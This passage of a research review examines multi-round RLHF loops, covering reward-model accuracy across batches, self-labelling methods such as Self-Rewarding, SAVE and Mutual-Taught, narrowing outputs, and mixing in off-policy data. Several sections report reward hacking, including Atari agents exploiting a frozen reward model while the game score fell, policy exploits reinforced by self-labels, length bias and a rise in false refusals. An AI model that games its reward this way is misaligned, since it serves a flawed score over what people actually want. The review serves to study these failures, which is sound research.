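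This rules out dataset size as the explanation, but other differences remain. Only a third of the mixture came from online policies, so some of the gain may be due to the best-of-n portion. Each run also took most of its policy training prompts from its own comparisons, so the two policies were trained on different conversations. The experiment compared only one mixture with one baseline, so it doesn't show how much each round contributed.

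Nie and colleagues report figures for successive rounds in their account of Meta's chat characters. Between September and December 2024, they collected four batches of comparisons and, after each one, retrained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. They then tested every reward model on every batch. The table gives accuracy on conversations that annotators judged from a written record.

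| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Reward models were 56% to 62% accurate on a future batch, and 72% to 74% accurate after training on data from that batch. Their accuracy on older batches didn't fall. Accuracy was lower for conversations that annotators held with the characters themselves. Reward models scored 50% to 55% on future batches of these conversations, hardly better than guessing, and 61% to 67% after training on them.

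Bai and colleagues found that better responses remained harder to rank even after training on them, but Meta's later batches were about as easy to learn as its first. Meta's reward models therefore scored low on future batches mostly because they lacked data from those batches. Users, product features and some of the annotation questions also changed between batches, along with the policy, and any of these changes could make an old reward model less accurate.

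Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after launch increased engagement over the version before. The twelfth version failed, although it had a 70.7% win rate according to the reward model trained on user traffic. Its win rate was only 43.7% according to another reward model, trained on internal conversations. Developers could use such a disagreement as a warning before a live test. The next three versions stayed within Meta's new limit on win rates and increased engagement again. But engagement is only a partial measure of quality, since people can spend longer with a character for reasons they wouldn't endorse.

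### Training a new policy on the finished reward model

A policy can perform well even if the reward model that trained it has serious errors. Because the two were trained together, the policy may have moved past the regions that the reward model scores inaccurately before those errors appeared. To check for this, researchers freeze the finished reward model and use it to train a new policy from scratch.

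Ibarz and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, took the reward model from the most successful run on each of nine games, after as many as 6,800 labels, and trained a new agent on it. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, even though it had a finished reward model from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, finding behaviours that raised the predicted reward while the game score fell.

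The original agents also encountered such loopholes, but once an exploit became common in an agent's play, it appeared in the clips that labellers compared. They could then mark it down, and the next reward model scored it lower. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward model. This supports the optimistic view that the loop corrects overrated behaviour, but the finished reward model was safe only for an agent that had already learned to avoid its remaining loopholes.

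In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied what makes these failures worse, using a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. They kept the number of comparisons the same and varied how long the original policy trained between requests for labels, from a total of 1 million steps to 8 million. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and used each one to train five new policies.

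More training made the original policies better and the new ones worse, probably because of the clips being compared. With 8 million steps, nearly all the clips showed good running, while with 1 million they ranged from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on mostly good clips learns to distinguish between good runners but provides little guidance on how a beginner should improve, which an untrained policy needs.

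They also studied a small grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. The original policies rarely left that room, so the labels hardly constrained the scores for the outside room, and a single reward model sometimes gave it a very high score by accident. New policies trained with a single reward model sometimes did much better than the originals, and about as often did much worse. Averaging five reward models removed the failures, because the accidental high scores rarely coincided. In the grid, however, training the original policy for longer did not make the failures significantly worse.

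New language-model policies seldom start from random weights, so they are less exposed to this problem. But developers who restart from the supervised model each round, as Wolf and colleagues recommend, face a mild version of it. Their latest reward model has to accurately score both the supervised model's responses and those of the last trained policy. This may be another reason to keep the early comparisons, since those cover the supervised model's responses.

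*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* had better results with new policies, as described earlier, except for the late deterioration in its glucose simulation. In the pandemic simulation, training the new policy for longer improved it. Two features of the method may have helped. It corrects a reward function written by a person instead of learning one from scratch, and every comparison includes behaviour from a fixed reference policy, so the data never come only from the latest policy.

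Measuring accuracy on held-out comparisons is no substitute for this test. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a low enough expected error guarantees a good policy, but a reward model whose error on its data is low, though not that low, can still produce a poor one. This happens mainly because training moves the policy towards responses that were rare in the data.

### Do the labelled comparisons become narrower?

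The HalfCheetah experiment is the clearest measurement of a labelled dataset becoming narrower. It also shows that the pace of collection can cause this narrowing, since policies that trained for longer between label requests had already stopped behaving poorly when the labels arrived.

Bai and colleagues found that the range of response quality in their dataset widened over three stages of collection. They scored comparisons from each stage with their final reward model and found that quality rose from the early models to best-of-n sampling and again to the online policies. Because they kept the earlier data, the full dataset gained many more good responses without losing the mediocre ones. But a wider range of scores doesn't guarantee more varied responses, since many excellent answers may all take the same approach. Bai and colleagues didn't report how varied the online portion was.

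Their harmlessness data had a gap that did affect behaviour. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the models and, at each turn, continued the conversation with the *more* harmful of two responses. The dataset therefore covered bad behaviour thoroughly but contained few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Many early policies learned to give the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. More labels of the same kind would have done little to correct this, because choosing the more harmful response kept steering conversations away from good replies. The developers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response in future.

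To keep its prompts varied, Meta's team removed near-duplicate conversations, limited each character to 3% of the sample, and reserved at least 10% for the first turn of a conversation. These rules prevent a few popular characters from dominating the labels, but the two responses to a prompt can still be too similar for a useful comparison.

### Do the outputs become narrower?

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters over several rounds on general-knowledge questions, mathematics and programming. In each round, the model produced 50 answers to each problem, and they sorted these into right and wrong by checking the final answer. One method fine-tuned the model on the right answers, another ran DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers, and a third alternated between the two.

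Accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds, then levelled off or dipped slightly. With the alternating method, Mistral-7B went from 61.8% to 72.8% on a set of school mathematics problems. Wu, Li and Liu also found that its answers became less varied under all three methods, with fewer distinct word sequences, more similar meanings and, in the mathematics, fewer distinct equations. This was true of right and wrong answers alike, although DPO preserved slightly more variety in meaning than fine-tuning did.

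Here the label came from a known correct answer, so errors in a reward model can't be the cause. Training on successful samples makes them more likely, so the next round draws from a distribution that already favours them. This can narrow outputs even when every label is right. The methods also started each round from the previous round's model and trained only on the newest samples. Both choices did badly in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Restarting the model or keeping old samples might preserve more variety, but this experiment didn't test either.

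Wu, Li and Liu then took the problems that the first model had failed but a later one solved, and let the first model try each up to 64 times. It solved nearly all of them. They concluded that the rounds had mostly made the model better at choosing among answers it could already give. This fits the theoretical results on coverage, in which sampling from the current policy can make a good response more likely but can't supply one that the policy never produces.

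However, allowing many attempts can overstate a model's ability. On the general-knowledge questions, which have five options each, a model guessing at random would be right at least once in 64 attempts more than 99.99% of the time. The result is more convincing for mathematics, where a lucky guess is much less likely. Even there, a model that goes from occasionally right to reliably right has become more useful.

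A further test checked whether improvement carried over to harder problems. Models trained on school mathematics attempted algebra questions at five levels of difficulty. The two methods that included fine-tuning reduced overall accuracy. DPO increased it, but the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest questions grew relative to accuracy on the easiest, which the overall figure alone would not show.

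Narrow fine-tuning data can also cause a model to lose a skill. Llama 2 lost some of its ability to rhyme when it was trained only on the previous version's best samples. If the latest model writes few good rhymes, or the reward model ranks them below other responses, the next training set will contain few of them. This could happen even if the developer has a broad set of labeled comparisons, because the narrowing occurs in the fine-tuning data.

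### Repeated phrases, emojis and length in a product

Nie and colleagues found that their model for Meta's chat characters overused phrases such as "OMG" (4.1% frequency) and "mind blown" (3.2%). They traced part of the problem to the model copying undesirable patterns from the prompt. Since a chat prompt includes the model's own earlier messages, a phrase can spread through the conversation history as well as through rewards. Removing the phrases from the fine-tuning data and the reinforcement learning prompts reduced repetition in live traffic by 60%.

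Emoji use also rose sharply in the eleventh and twelfth versions and then fell. False refusals followed a similar course, rising in the fifth and sixth versions and then declining. Nie and colleagues describe their process as self-correcting, but the team intervened to correct emoji use. They tracked how often emojis appeared, noticed the rise, and changed both the annotation guidelines and the mix of data. Ordinary comparisons between two emoji-filled responses might have taken much longer to reveal the problem.

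Length raises a similar concern, and Wolf and colleagues list a bias towards long responses among the common forms of overoptimisation. A simple calculation shows when it accumulates over rounds. Suppose response lengths under the reference policy follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and a reward model mistakenly adds $\lambda$ points per token. Under the KL-penalised objective, the optimal policy's average length is

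$$m + \frac{\lambda s^2}{\beta}$$

With a standard deviation of 50 tokens, an error of 0.001 points per token and β = 0.1, responses become 25 tokens longer. If the reference policy stays fixed and the error doesn't change, they stay 25 tokens longer in every later round. If each round's policy becomes the next reference, they grow by another 25 tokens each round and are 100 tokens longer after four rounds.

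In this calculation the spread of lengths doesn't change, so pairs still contain one longer and one shorter response. Length is therefore easier to correct than a habit that appears in every response. Labellers' choices will keep reducing the error unless the labellers share the preference for length, in which case further rounds will confirm it.

The average length of Meta's responses stayed between about 50 and 65 tokens across all 15 versions. Among other precautions, the team had filtered out pairs with large differences in length and penalised long responses during reinforcement learning. Filtering prevents the reward model from using length as a shortcut, but it also removes the comparisons that would show how long people want responses to be.

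### Retraining directly on the responses people choose

Some loops have no reward model; people pick the outputs they like, and the next model trains to reproduce them. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) credits Ferbach and colleagues (2024) with showing that this kind of selection can steer a model towards human preferences even when the model trains on its own outputs.

The earlier A/B example illustrates why. People prefer B, the response that asks what the user meant, in three of four comparisons with A. If the current model gives B with probability $p$, and the next model exactly reproduces the winners of random pairs, the new probability is

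$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\times\tfrac{3}{4} = \frac{p(3-p)}{2}$$

B's share starts at 50% and rises to 63%, 74%, 84% and 91% over four rounds. With enough comparisons, the model moves steadily toward what labellers prefer, because there is no estimated score that one bad batch could leave far from the truth.

The better response, B, spreads slowly when it starts out rare. From 1%, it reaches only about 41% after ten rounds, and from 0% it never appears. The process also has no KL penalty to preserve variety. Once B dominates, A's share roughly halves each round and tends towards zero, even though A wins a quarter of its comparisons with B. If those wins come from a minority of users who consistently prefer a direct answer, those users eventually stop getting one.

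Selection can also lose its effect when models train on each other's outputs, as many now do. Suppose a second model's labellers have the opposite taste and prefer A in three of four comparisons. Both models train on an equal mixture of the two sets of winners. If they start with the same share of B, the two selections cancel and neither model changes, however many comparisons the first model's labellers make. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* analyses such systems in general and finds that interactions between models can weaken the benefit of curation or reverse it, so that selecting better outputs for one model eventually makes that model worse.

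## What changes when a model in the loop supplies the labels?

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many multi-round projects use a model to compare the responses instead. The source of that model's judgements determines whether the loop can correct an error.

With *outside labels*, people or a separately trained judge compare each round's responses, and their labels can contradict the reward model whenever a pair differs in the feature it misjudges. With a *fixed reward model*, the same model labels every round, as in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. Extra rounds bring the policy closer to what the reward model scores highly but don't change the reward model's errors. With *self-labels*, the reward model or the policy trains on labels it produced, which can reduce its errors or make them worse.

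Only labels from outside the loop add new information about what people want. Suppose one population of users likes long answers and another dislikes them. Starting from the same models, a self-labelling loop would produce the same labels and final policy for both, and so would a loop with a fixed reward model. At least one population would be badly served, and no data from inside the loop would show it.

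Agreement between models is weak evidence for a similar reason. Two judges that are each right on 70% of pairs agree on 58% of them if their errors are independent, but on 100% if they make the same errors. If they make the same errors, a policy that learns to satisfy one judge will also satisfy the other, so the second judge will appear to confirm the first.

### How a self-label can change a score

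If a reward model sampled labels from its own predicted probabilities, the labels would match its predictions on average, and the expected Bradley-Terry update would be zero. Most methods instead label the higher-scoring response the winner. Training then widens the score gap in proportion to $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$, so a pair's own label can never reverse its ranking. Any correction must come from other pairs that share features with it.

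Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and wrongly adds half a point for the longer one. When it labels a pair with only one correct answer, it picks that answer regardless of length, so retraining on these labels lowers the length bonus. When both answers are correct or both are wrong, it picks the longer one, and retraining raises the bonus. If the two answers in each pair always differ in length, and length is unrelated to correctness, the bonus at first falls only if more than 79% of pairs differ in correctness. Two answers sampled independently from the same policy differ in correctness at most half the time, so the bonus grows. If people who don't care about length labeled the pairs instead, the bonus would shrink no matter how many pairs differed in correctness.

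Keeping only the labels the model is confident about, a common safeguard, doesn't help here. A filter that required a gap of at least 1 point would keep only the pairs in which the correct answer was also longer, and those labels raise both weights. Such filters can remove random mistakes, but the model's confidence may come from a systematic bias.

### The policy as its own judge

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a very simple version, in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of its probability under the current policy, and that policy is also the reference. Putting this reward into the standard KL-penalised solution gives

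$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, a policy that favours B over A by 3 to 1 moves to 9 to 1 and then 81 to 1. A policy that favours A by 3 to 1 moves towards A just as fast. This is useful when the model's most likely answer is usually right, and harmful when it isn't.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, instead asked the model to grade responses against written criteria. Grading can draw on knowledge that the model doesn't reliably use when writing, so its grades can improve its answers even if no new information enters the loop. They used the following procedure:

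1. Fine-tune Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of grading, keeping only grades that agreed with human rankings.
2. Sample four responses to each new prompt from the current model.
3. Have the same model grade each response three times, out of 5, and average the grades.
4. Pair the highest-graded response with the lowest, drop ties, and run DPO.
5. Return to step 2 with the new model.

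"Self-Rewarding Language Models" reports two self-labelled rounds, with 3,964 and 6,942 pairs. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% before these rounds to 15.4% after the first and 20.4% after the second. The paper also reports that the model's grades came to agree better with human rankings. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, which the paper suggests is because the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows. The loop was not completely closed, since checkpoint comparisons by another company's model, Claude 2, determined when each DPO run stopped.

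Smaller models may benefit for fewer rounds. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) report in *CREAM* that gains in models of about 7 billion parameters can fade after several rounds, and they suspect accumulated bias is the cause. In their version, the policy's own DPO log-ratios determine which response is preferred. They prove that alternating between labelling and training converges, because both steps lower the same loss. But that loss measures how well the model fits its own labels, so the proof doesn't show that the labels are good.

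As a remedy, CREAM has the previous round's model rank the same responses. If the two rankings have a consistency rate $C$, training gives the chosen label a weight of $C$ and the opposite label $1-C$. With $C = 0.8$, the loss is lowest when the model predicts an 80% preference instead of certainty. This should reduce the damage from near-ties, on which successive models often disagree. It does little about a shared bias, because both models will rank the responses consistently.

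A variant called Meta-Rewarding has the model also evaluate its own gradings, so that its judging keeps improving. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) presents this as a response to judges that stagnate and invite reward hacking. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared Meta-Rewarding with iterative DPO under a fixed reward model, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Over three rounds, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 34.2% to 36.4% and then 37.5% with Meta-Rewarding, and from 33.6% to 43.4% and then 47.2% with the fixed reward model. A fixed reward model may therefore be the better choice if it starts out more accurate than the model's own judging.

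### Reward models that train on their own labels

Self-labelling can make a reward model considerably more accurate when human labels are scarce. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, trained reward models on 15% of the available comparisons, had them score the rest, and retrained them on the pairs they scored most confidently. After three loops, accuracy had risen by an average of 7.88 points across 12 combinations of model and dataset, to within 0.3 points of reward models trained on all the labels. In nine of the 12 cases the test labels came from people, so the gain in those cases was more than agreement between models. The underlying language models had also been fine-tuned on responses that annotators preferred, so the method used more human information than the labels on 15% of the comparisons.

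Their convergence theorem assumes that the reward model starts out more than 50% accurate, and that more than half of its confident labels are correct in every loop. These conditions are too weak to show that accuracy never falls. A model that is right on 70% of all pairs could be right on only 55% of those it labels confidently, and training on those labels could make it worse. Average accuracy can also hide a consistent error. If a reward model is right on 90% of pairs in four-fifths of the data but only 10% in the remaining fifth, its overall accuracy is 74%, and self-training may entrench its mistakes on that fifth.

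The second loop brought the smallest gains and made Llama 2 13B less accurate on one dataset. The policy was not part of the loop, because the responses came from fixed datasets and policy training began only afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can extend a small set of human labels, but it does not test what happens when policy training exploits the reward model's errors.

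Shi and colleagues' method, Mutual-Taught, includes the policy in the loop. It first trains the policy with DPO on pairs that the reward model has ranked. The old and new policies then answer the same prompts, and the method trains the reward model on these pairs, assuming that the new policy's answer is better. It skips a pair if the reward model already scores the new answer lower than the old one by more than one standard deviation.

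These labels can contradict the reward model on individual pairs where it scores the old answer slightly higher. But the reward model's scores guided how the policy changed. If the policy has learned an exploit, its new answers will contain it, and training on these labels will push the reward model to score the exploit even higher.

Shi and colleagues found that mixing these comparisons with earlier pairs, labelled by the original reward model, worked better than using either alone. Removing the comparisons lowered the policy's win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 by 6.3 points. Removing the earlier pairs lowered it less, but made the reward model slightly less accurate. Shi and colleagues suggest that the earlier pairs prevent forgetting while the comparisons help the reward model follow the policy. Both sets of labels still trace back to the original reward model.

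With the mixture, the policy's win rate rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% for iterative DPO with the fixed reward model. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. Its accuracy in the reasoning category rose from 86.4% to 95.7%, while the average of the other three categories did not change. However, the policy's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.2% to 70.7%. Iterative DPO caused a similar fall, so updating the reward model was probably not the cause. Shi and colleagues also prove that the method improves steadily, but the proof assumes unbiased labels, so it does not apply when the model supplying the labels is biased.

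### SAVE and the search for hard examples

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, make the strongest case that a policy can improve its reward model without anyone else's labels. Their method, SAVE, works as follows:

1. Add a second output to a trained reward model. This *anchor* predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt.
2. Sample 16 responses to each prompt from the current policy and score them.
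3. Drop responses whose scores are close to the anchor.
4. Label the rest good if they score above the anchor and bad if they score below it. Skip prompts that have only one kind.
5. Train the reward model to separate the good responses from the bad, and refit the anchor to the average score.
6. Update the policy using the new scores.

A response's own label cannot move it to the other side of the anchor, but the loss can change the gap between its score and those of other good responses. If the anchor is 0 and two good responses score 3 and 1, a training step that adjusted each score separately would lower the first and raise the second. This helps if the reward model has overrated the first response, but hurts if that response really is much better. An overrated response can move below the anchor only through generalisation from other responses, as in the length example.

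The theory behind SAVE says that maximising reward leads the policy to produce hard examples for the reward model. The proof needs three conditions:

- The policy update increases the reward model's average squared error on the policy's responses.
- The self-supervised loss rises at least in proportion to that error.
- The change in the KL penalty doesn't cancel the effect.

The first condition describes overoptimisation, and Gauthier and colleagues predict alignment collapse from a similar premise. The argument depends mostly on the second condition. SAVE computes its loss from only the reward model's scores and anchor, so the loss would be the same whatever people preferred. The loss can track the true error only if the reward model tends to be uncertain where it is wrong. If the reward model confidently overrates a response, that response produces little loss.

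Even if all three conditions hold, the proof shows only that the examples are hard, not that their labels are right. Human labels would be especially valuable on these responses, but self-labels are likely to be least reliable there because they come from the scores that are wrong.

The experiments started from a reward model with 3 billion parameters and measured its average accuracy on six benchmarks, using two different policies to generate responses:

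| Training | Qwen2.5-3B policy | Qwen3-4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| More training on fixed preference data | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| SAVE | 76.7% | 77.3% |

Letting the policy move adds 0.3 and 0.8 points, the differences between the last two rows. About two-thirds of the larger gain comes from one benchmark, JudgeBench. The result also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm. With the Qwen3-4B policy, two alternative algorithms gave 76.8% and 76.5%, and the second was no better than freezing the policy. With the smaller policy, accuracy on a benchmark of human preferences fell from 68.4% to 67.5%. These results suggest that SAVE helps a little, but they only weakly support the claim that the moving policy supplies the useful examples.

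SAVE may work partly because its anchor is inaccurate. The anchor learns to predict the average score of each group of responses, but when Wang and colleagues replaced it with the actual average, accuracy fell sharply, to about 69%. One possible reason is that an actual average always has scores on both sides, so the method splits even a group of equally good responses. A learned anchor can be lower than every score in the group, in which case SAVE skips the prompt. In their published example, two equally correct answers score 7.5 and 7.7 while the anchor is 5.4.

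The trained policy's gains are more encouraging. A new policy trained on the finished reward model won 54.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.7% when trained on the original reward model. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests, the figures were 33.9% and 30.2%. The policy had won 31.9% there before any of this training. Since the new policy had no part in producing the labels, the improvement did not depend on the two models having adapted to each other.

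### When pseudo-labels add little

A baseline in Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, comes closer to testing self-labels alone. At each step, it treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt as winner and loser, and updates only the reward model's final layer. On chat tasks, this raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate by 0.8 to 2.6 points over a frozen reward model. On summarization, the win rate fell from about 75% to 67%, but extra training on standard preference pairs caused a similar fall, so self-labelling may not be the cause.

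Huang and colleagues attribute the small gains to the labels coming from the reward model's own scores. Their full method, R2M, also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states (its internal activations while processing a response). This raised the summarization win rate to about 81%. On chat with Llama 3 8B, one version reached 34.5%, but only 25.4% when random noise replaced the hidden states, so the activations were evidently useful. The policy and reward model were different models, and each may have learned things the other had not. But the reward model now depends partly on the policy's own representation of its answers, so the two could be more likely to share a mistake.

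### Would these tests have revealed drift?

None of these experiments combined a long run with an independent judge of the final policy.

| Method | Length of the main run | Main judge of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | 2 self-labelled rounds | GPT-4 |
| Self-Evolved Reward Learning | 3 loops, without the policy | GPT-4o |
| Mutual-Taught | 2 policy updates | GPT-4 Turbo |
| SAVE | 320 steps | GPT-4.1-mini |
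| R2M | About 100 steps on chat, 120 on summaries | GPT-4 |

SAVE also trained its reward model at a twentieth of the policy's learning rate, which left little room for errors to build up. All the judges were OpenAI models, and GPT-4 had labelled UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that several of these projects used. If the reward models had learned GPT-4's preferences, these judges could have counted a shared bias as quality. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAVE still needs human preference studies.

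Reward-model benchmarks are a more independent check when their labels come from people or known answers. But their responses are fixed in advance, so they cannot reveal a reward model's errors on a kind of response the policy has only just learned to give.

A longer Mutual-Taught run did show signs of drift. Over four policy updates, the win rate judged by GPT-4 Turbo went from 34.7% to 41.0%, 44.9% and then 40.3%. In the fourth update, the reward model still preferred the new policy's answers to the previous policy's on 57.7% of validation prompts, which would have looked like further progress without GPT-4 Turbo's judgments. Shi and colleagues' rule of stopping training when this figure fell below 60% caught the decline.

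## Does mixing in fixed prompts and off-policy responses help?

An outside judge can reveal that a loop has drifted, but developers can also try to prevent drift by adding data that the current models did not choose. Two controlled comparisons found that adding other models' responses improved the policy after one round of training, as long as the source of a response didn't reveal its label. Almost no studies have tested whether such additions help a loop correct its reward model over several rounds.

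### What each addition changes

Developers often combine three kinds of added data, each of which acts on a different step of the loop.

| Addition | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of prompts | Which requests reach the labellers | How varied the responses to each request are |
| Responses from other sources | Which responses the labellers compare | Which prompts come up, and any bias the labellers share |
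| Old labelled pairs | What the reward model or policy trains on | Which new comparisons the developer collects |

Fixed prompts matter most when a developer selects prompts by reward score, or when the policy has already written half of the conversation. Meta's rule reserves at least a tenth of its sample for first turns, and one merit of this is that an opening message contains nothing the policy wrote.

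But fixed prompts achieve little if both responses still come from one narrow policy. Suppose a developer labels 10,000 pairs per round and takes 1,000 of the prompts from a fixed set, 5% of which are of a kind the selection rule had stopped choosing. Those prompts now get 50 pairs per round instead of none. If the policy gives response type B only once in 82 times, as in the unlucky A/B example, about one of the 50 pairs will compare A with B. If one response in each pair instead comes from a source that gives both types equally often, about 25 will.

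More generally, if a feature appears in a fraction $p$ of the policy's responses and a fraction $q$ of the other source's, the share of informative pairs is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

Responses from another source help correct a habit of the policy when that source differs in the habit. If the policy opens every answer with an apology, pairing it with a source that apologises 20% of the time makes 80% of pairs informative about apologising, compared with only 10% for a source that apologises 90% of the time. An old checkpoint is useful against habits the policy has picked up since, but another developer's model may share the habit if both models learned from similar data. People can write responses that no model gives, at a much higher price.

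### Prompts chosen by people or by the models

No one seems to have published an experiment that keeps a share of prompts fixed over several rounds and checks whether the reward model recovers from its errors. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It compares new human prompts with prompts that its system, eva, developed from earlier ones.

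For each prompt, eva samples several responses and measures the gap between the highest and lowest reward scores. It picks prompts with probability proportional to that gap, has a language model rewrite them into new prompts, and runs DPO on the best and worst responses to each. The policy was Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and a single fixed reward model scored all the responses. Both versions went through the same first round of training on human prompts. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, where the starting model scored 41.3%.

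| Round | Human prompts, 10,000 per round | Evolved prompts, 10,000 per round | Human prompts, 20,000 per round | Evolved prompts, 20,000 per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shared) | 51.6% | 51.6% | 53.2% | 53.2% |
| 2 | 59.8% | 60.1% | 47.0% | 59.5% |
| 3 | 61.2% | 62.0% | 46.8% | 60.0% |
| 4 | not run | 62.2% | not run | 61.4% |

Human and evolved prompts worked about equally well at 10,000 per round, but training on 20,000 human prompts per round made the policy worse. This is hard to explain by the prompts alone, since the same source worked well at the smaller size and Ye and colleagues did not tune the settings extensively. The policy trained on evolved prompts also wrote answers 37% longer in the second round, and longer answers tend to score well with language-model judges.

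The evolved prompts shifted towards mathematics and coding over the rounds. Ye and colleagues see this as a useful curriculum, but it left other subjects with a smaller share of the training data. Keeping a fixed share of original prompts would limit that shift. An online version of eva mixes original and evolved prompts in each batch until the originals run out, but Ye and colleagues did not test different shares.

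The experiment also can't show whether prompt selection preserves errors in the reward model, because that model never changed. Eva's selection rule, like Meta's, could preserve them, because it skips any prompt whose responses all wrongly receive the same high score. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their evolved prompts may fall outside the range where the reward model is reliable, and they suggest retraining it as the prompts change.

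It is also unclear which prompts a selection rule should favour. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, found that the best prompts were those on which different models' responses received similar scores, which is roughly the opposite of eva's rule. He and colleagues suggest that models learn finer distinctions from such prompts. The two rules measure different things, since eva compares responses from one policy and AIR compares responses from several models. Still, a developer who followed either rule without a fixed share would exclude prompts that rank highest under the other.

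A fixed set of prompts also needs to come from a broad source, because fixing the set doesn't make it diverse, particularly if the model being trained wrote it. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), a model was told to write 6,400 arithmetic problems covering a wide range of difficulty before training. These problems were less varied than the ones it wrote one at a time during training, and it learned less from them.

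### Mixing on-policy and off-policy responses

There is better evidence on off-policy responses than on fixed prompts. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) compared on-policy and off-policy data while keeping the algorithm and the number of pairs the same. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models with DPO on the 60,000 prompts of UltraFeedback. The off-policy responses came from the dataset's pool of models, and the on-policy responses came from each model before training. A 27-billion-parameter reward model labelled both sets.

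For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on-policy data gave a higher win rate than off-policy data on mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0), but a lower one on creative writing (by 2.9) and personal recommendations (by 3.3). Differences in answer length did not explain the pattern. One plausible reason is that a creative request has many different good answers, and a single model samples only some of them.

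Li and Khashabi then drew responses from both sources with equal probability. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.5% | 24.4% |
| Off-policy only | 14.2% | 27.9% |
| On-policy only | 15.2% | 27.3% |
| Off-policy pairs, with a KL penalty on unlabelled on-policy samples | 18.1% | 27.9% |
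| Equal mixture | 20.6% | 29.4% |

The fourth row is Song and colleagues' method, described earlier. The mixture also did best on a second dataset and on an average of eight other benchmarks. The 6.03-point average gain in Li and Khashabi's abstract matches the Tulu results. For Llama, the average gain over the two single-source methods was about 3.0 points.

The mixture's benefit does not seem to come from variety alone, because making Llama's responses more varied did not help. Raising its sampling temperature from 1 to 3 lowered the win rate from 26.9% to 26.2%, and asking it for deliberately different answers lowered it to 21.4%. In both cases the responses got worse as they became more varied. The mixture may work partly by giving the policy better answers to learn from, since UltraFeedback includes responses from stronger models such as GPT-4. But better answers can't be the whole explanation,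 because training on the off-policy responses alone helped much less.

Keeping only the 40% of off-policy pairs with the highest reward scores improved the mixture further. In a loop, this filter would be risky because it would discard good responses that the reward model underrates, and a developer most needs outside data for those responses.

He and colleagues tested how to combine on-policy and off-policy responses within pairs. They started from the same Tulu model and, for each prompt, took four responses from it and four from other models. Llama 3.1 70B scored every response from 0 to 9. They compared different ways of building four pairs per prompt, keeping the distribution of score gaps the same. Pairing one on-policy response with each of the four off-policy ones beat purely off-policy pairs by 1.38 points and purely on-policy pairs by 2.56, averaged over six benchmarks.

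The gain was smaller when He and colleagues added this pairing to a dataset they had already improved in other ways, raising the average from 43.96 to 44.61. Better scoring of the responses had raised it by 1.78. So mixing helped, but a developer with poor labels would have gained more by improving the labels.

### When the source of a response predicts its label

Mixing failed badly when He and colleagues let one source supply all the winning responses. They compared the arrangement above with two others that also took half their responses from each source. The figures are averages over three benchmarks, and the model's average before training was 16.9.

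| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Either source can win | 29.4 |
| On-policy response always wins | 23.4 |
| Off-policy response always wins | 15.9 |

In the last arrangement, training made the model slightly worse. He et al. suggest that the model learned to recognise the source of a response from superficial patterns. DPO also kept lowering the probability of everything the model would normally write when the model's own responses always lost.

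Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how strong such a shortcut can be. Suppose one model writes every winner and another writes every loser, and a stylistic feature appears in a fraction $p_c$ of the winners and $p_r$ of the losers. Guessing the label from that feature alone, and tossing a coin when both responses have it or neither does, succeeds with probability

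$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

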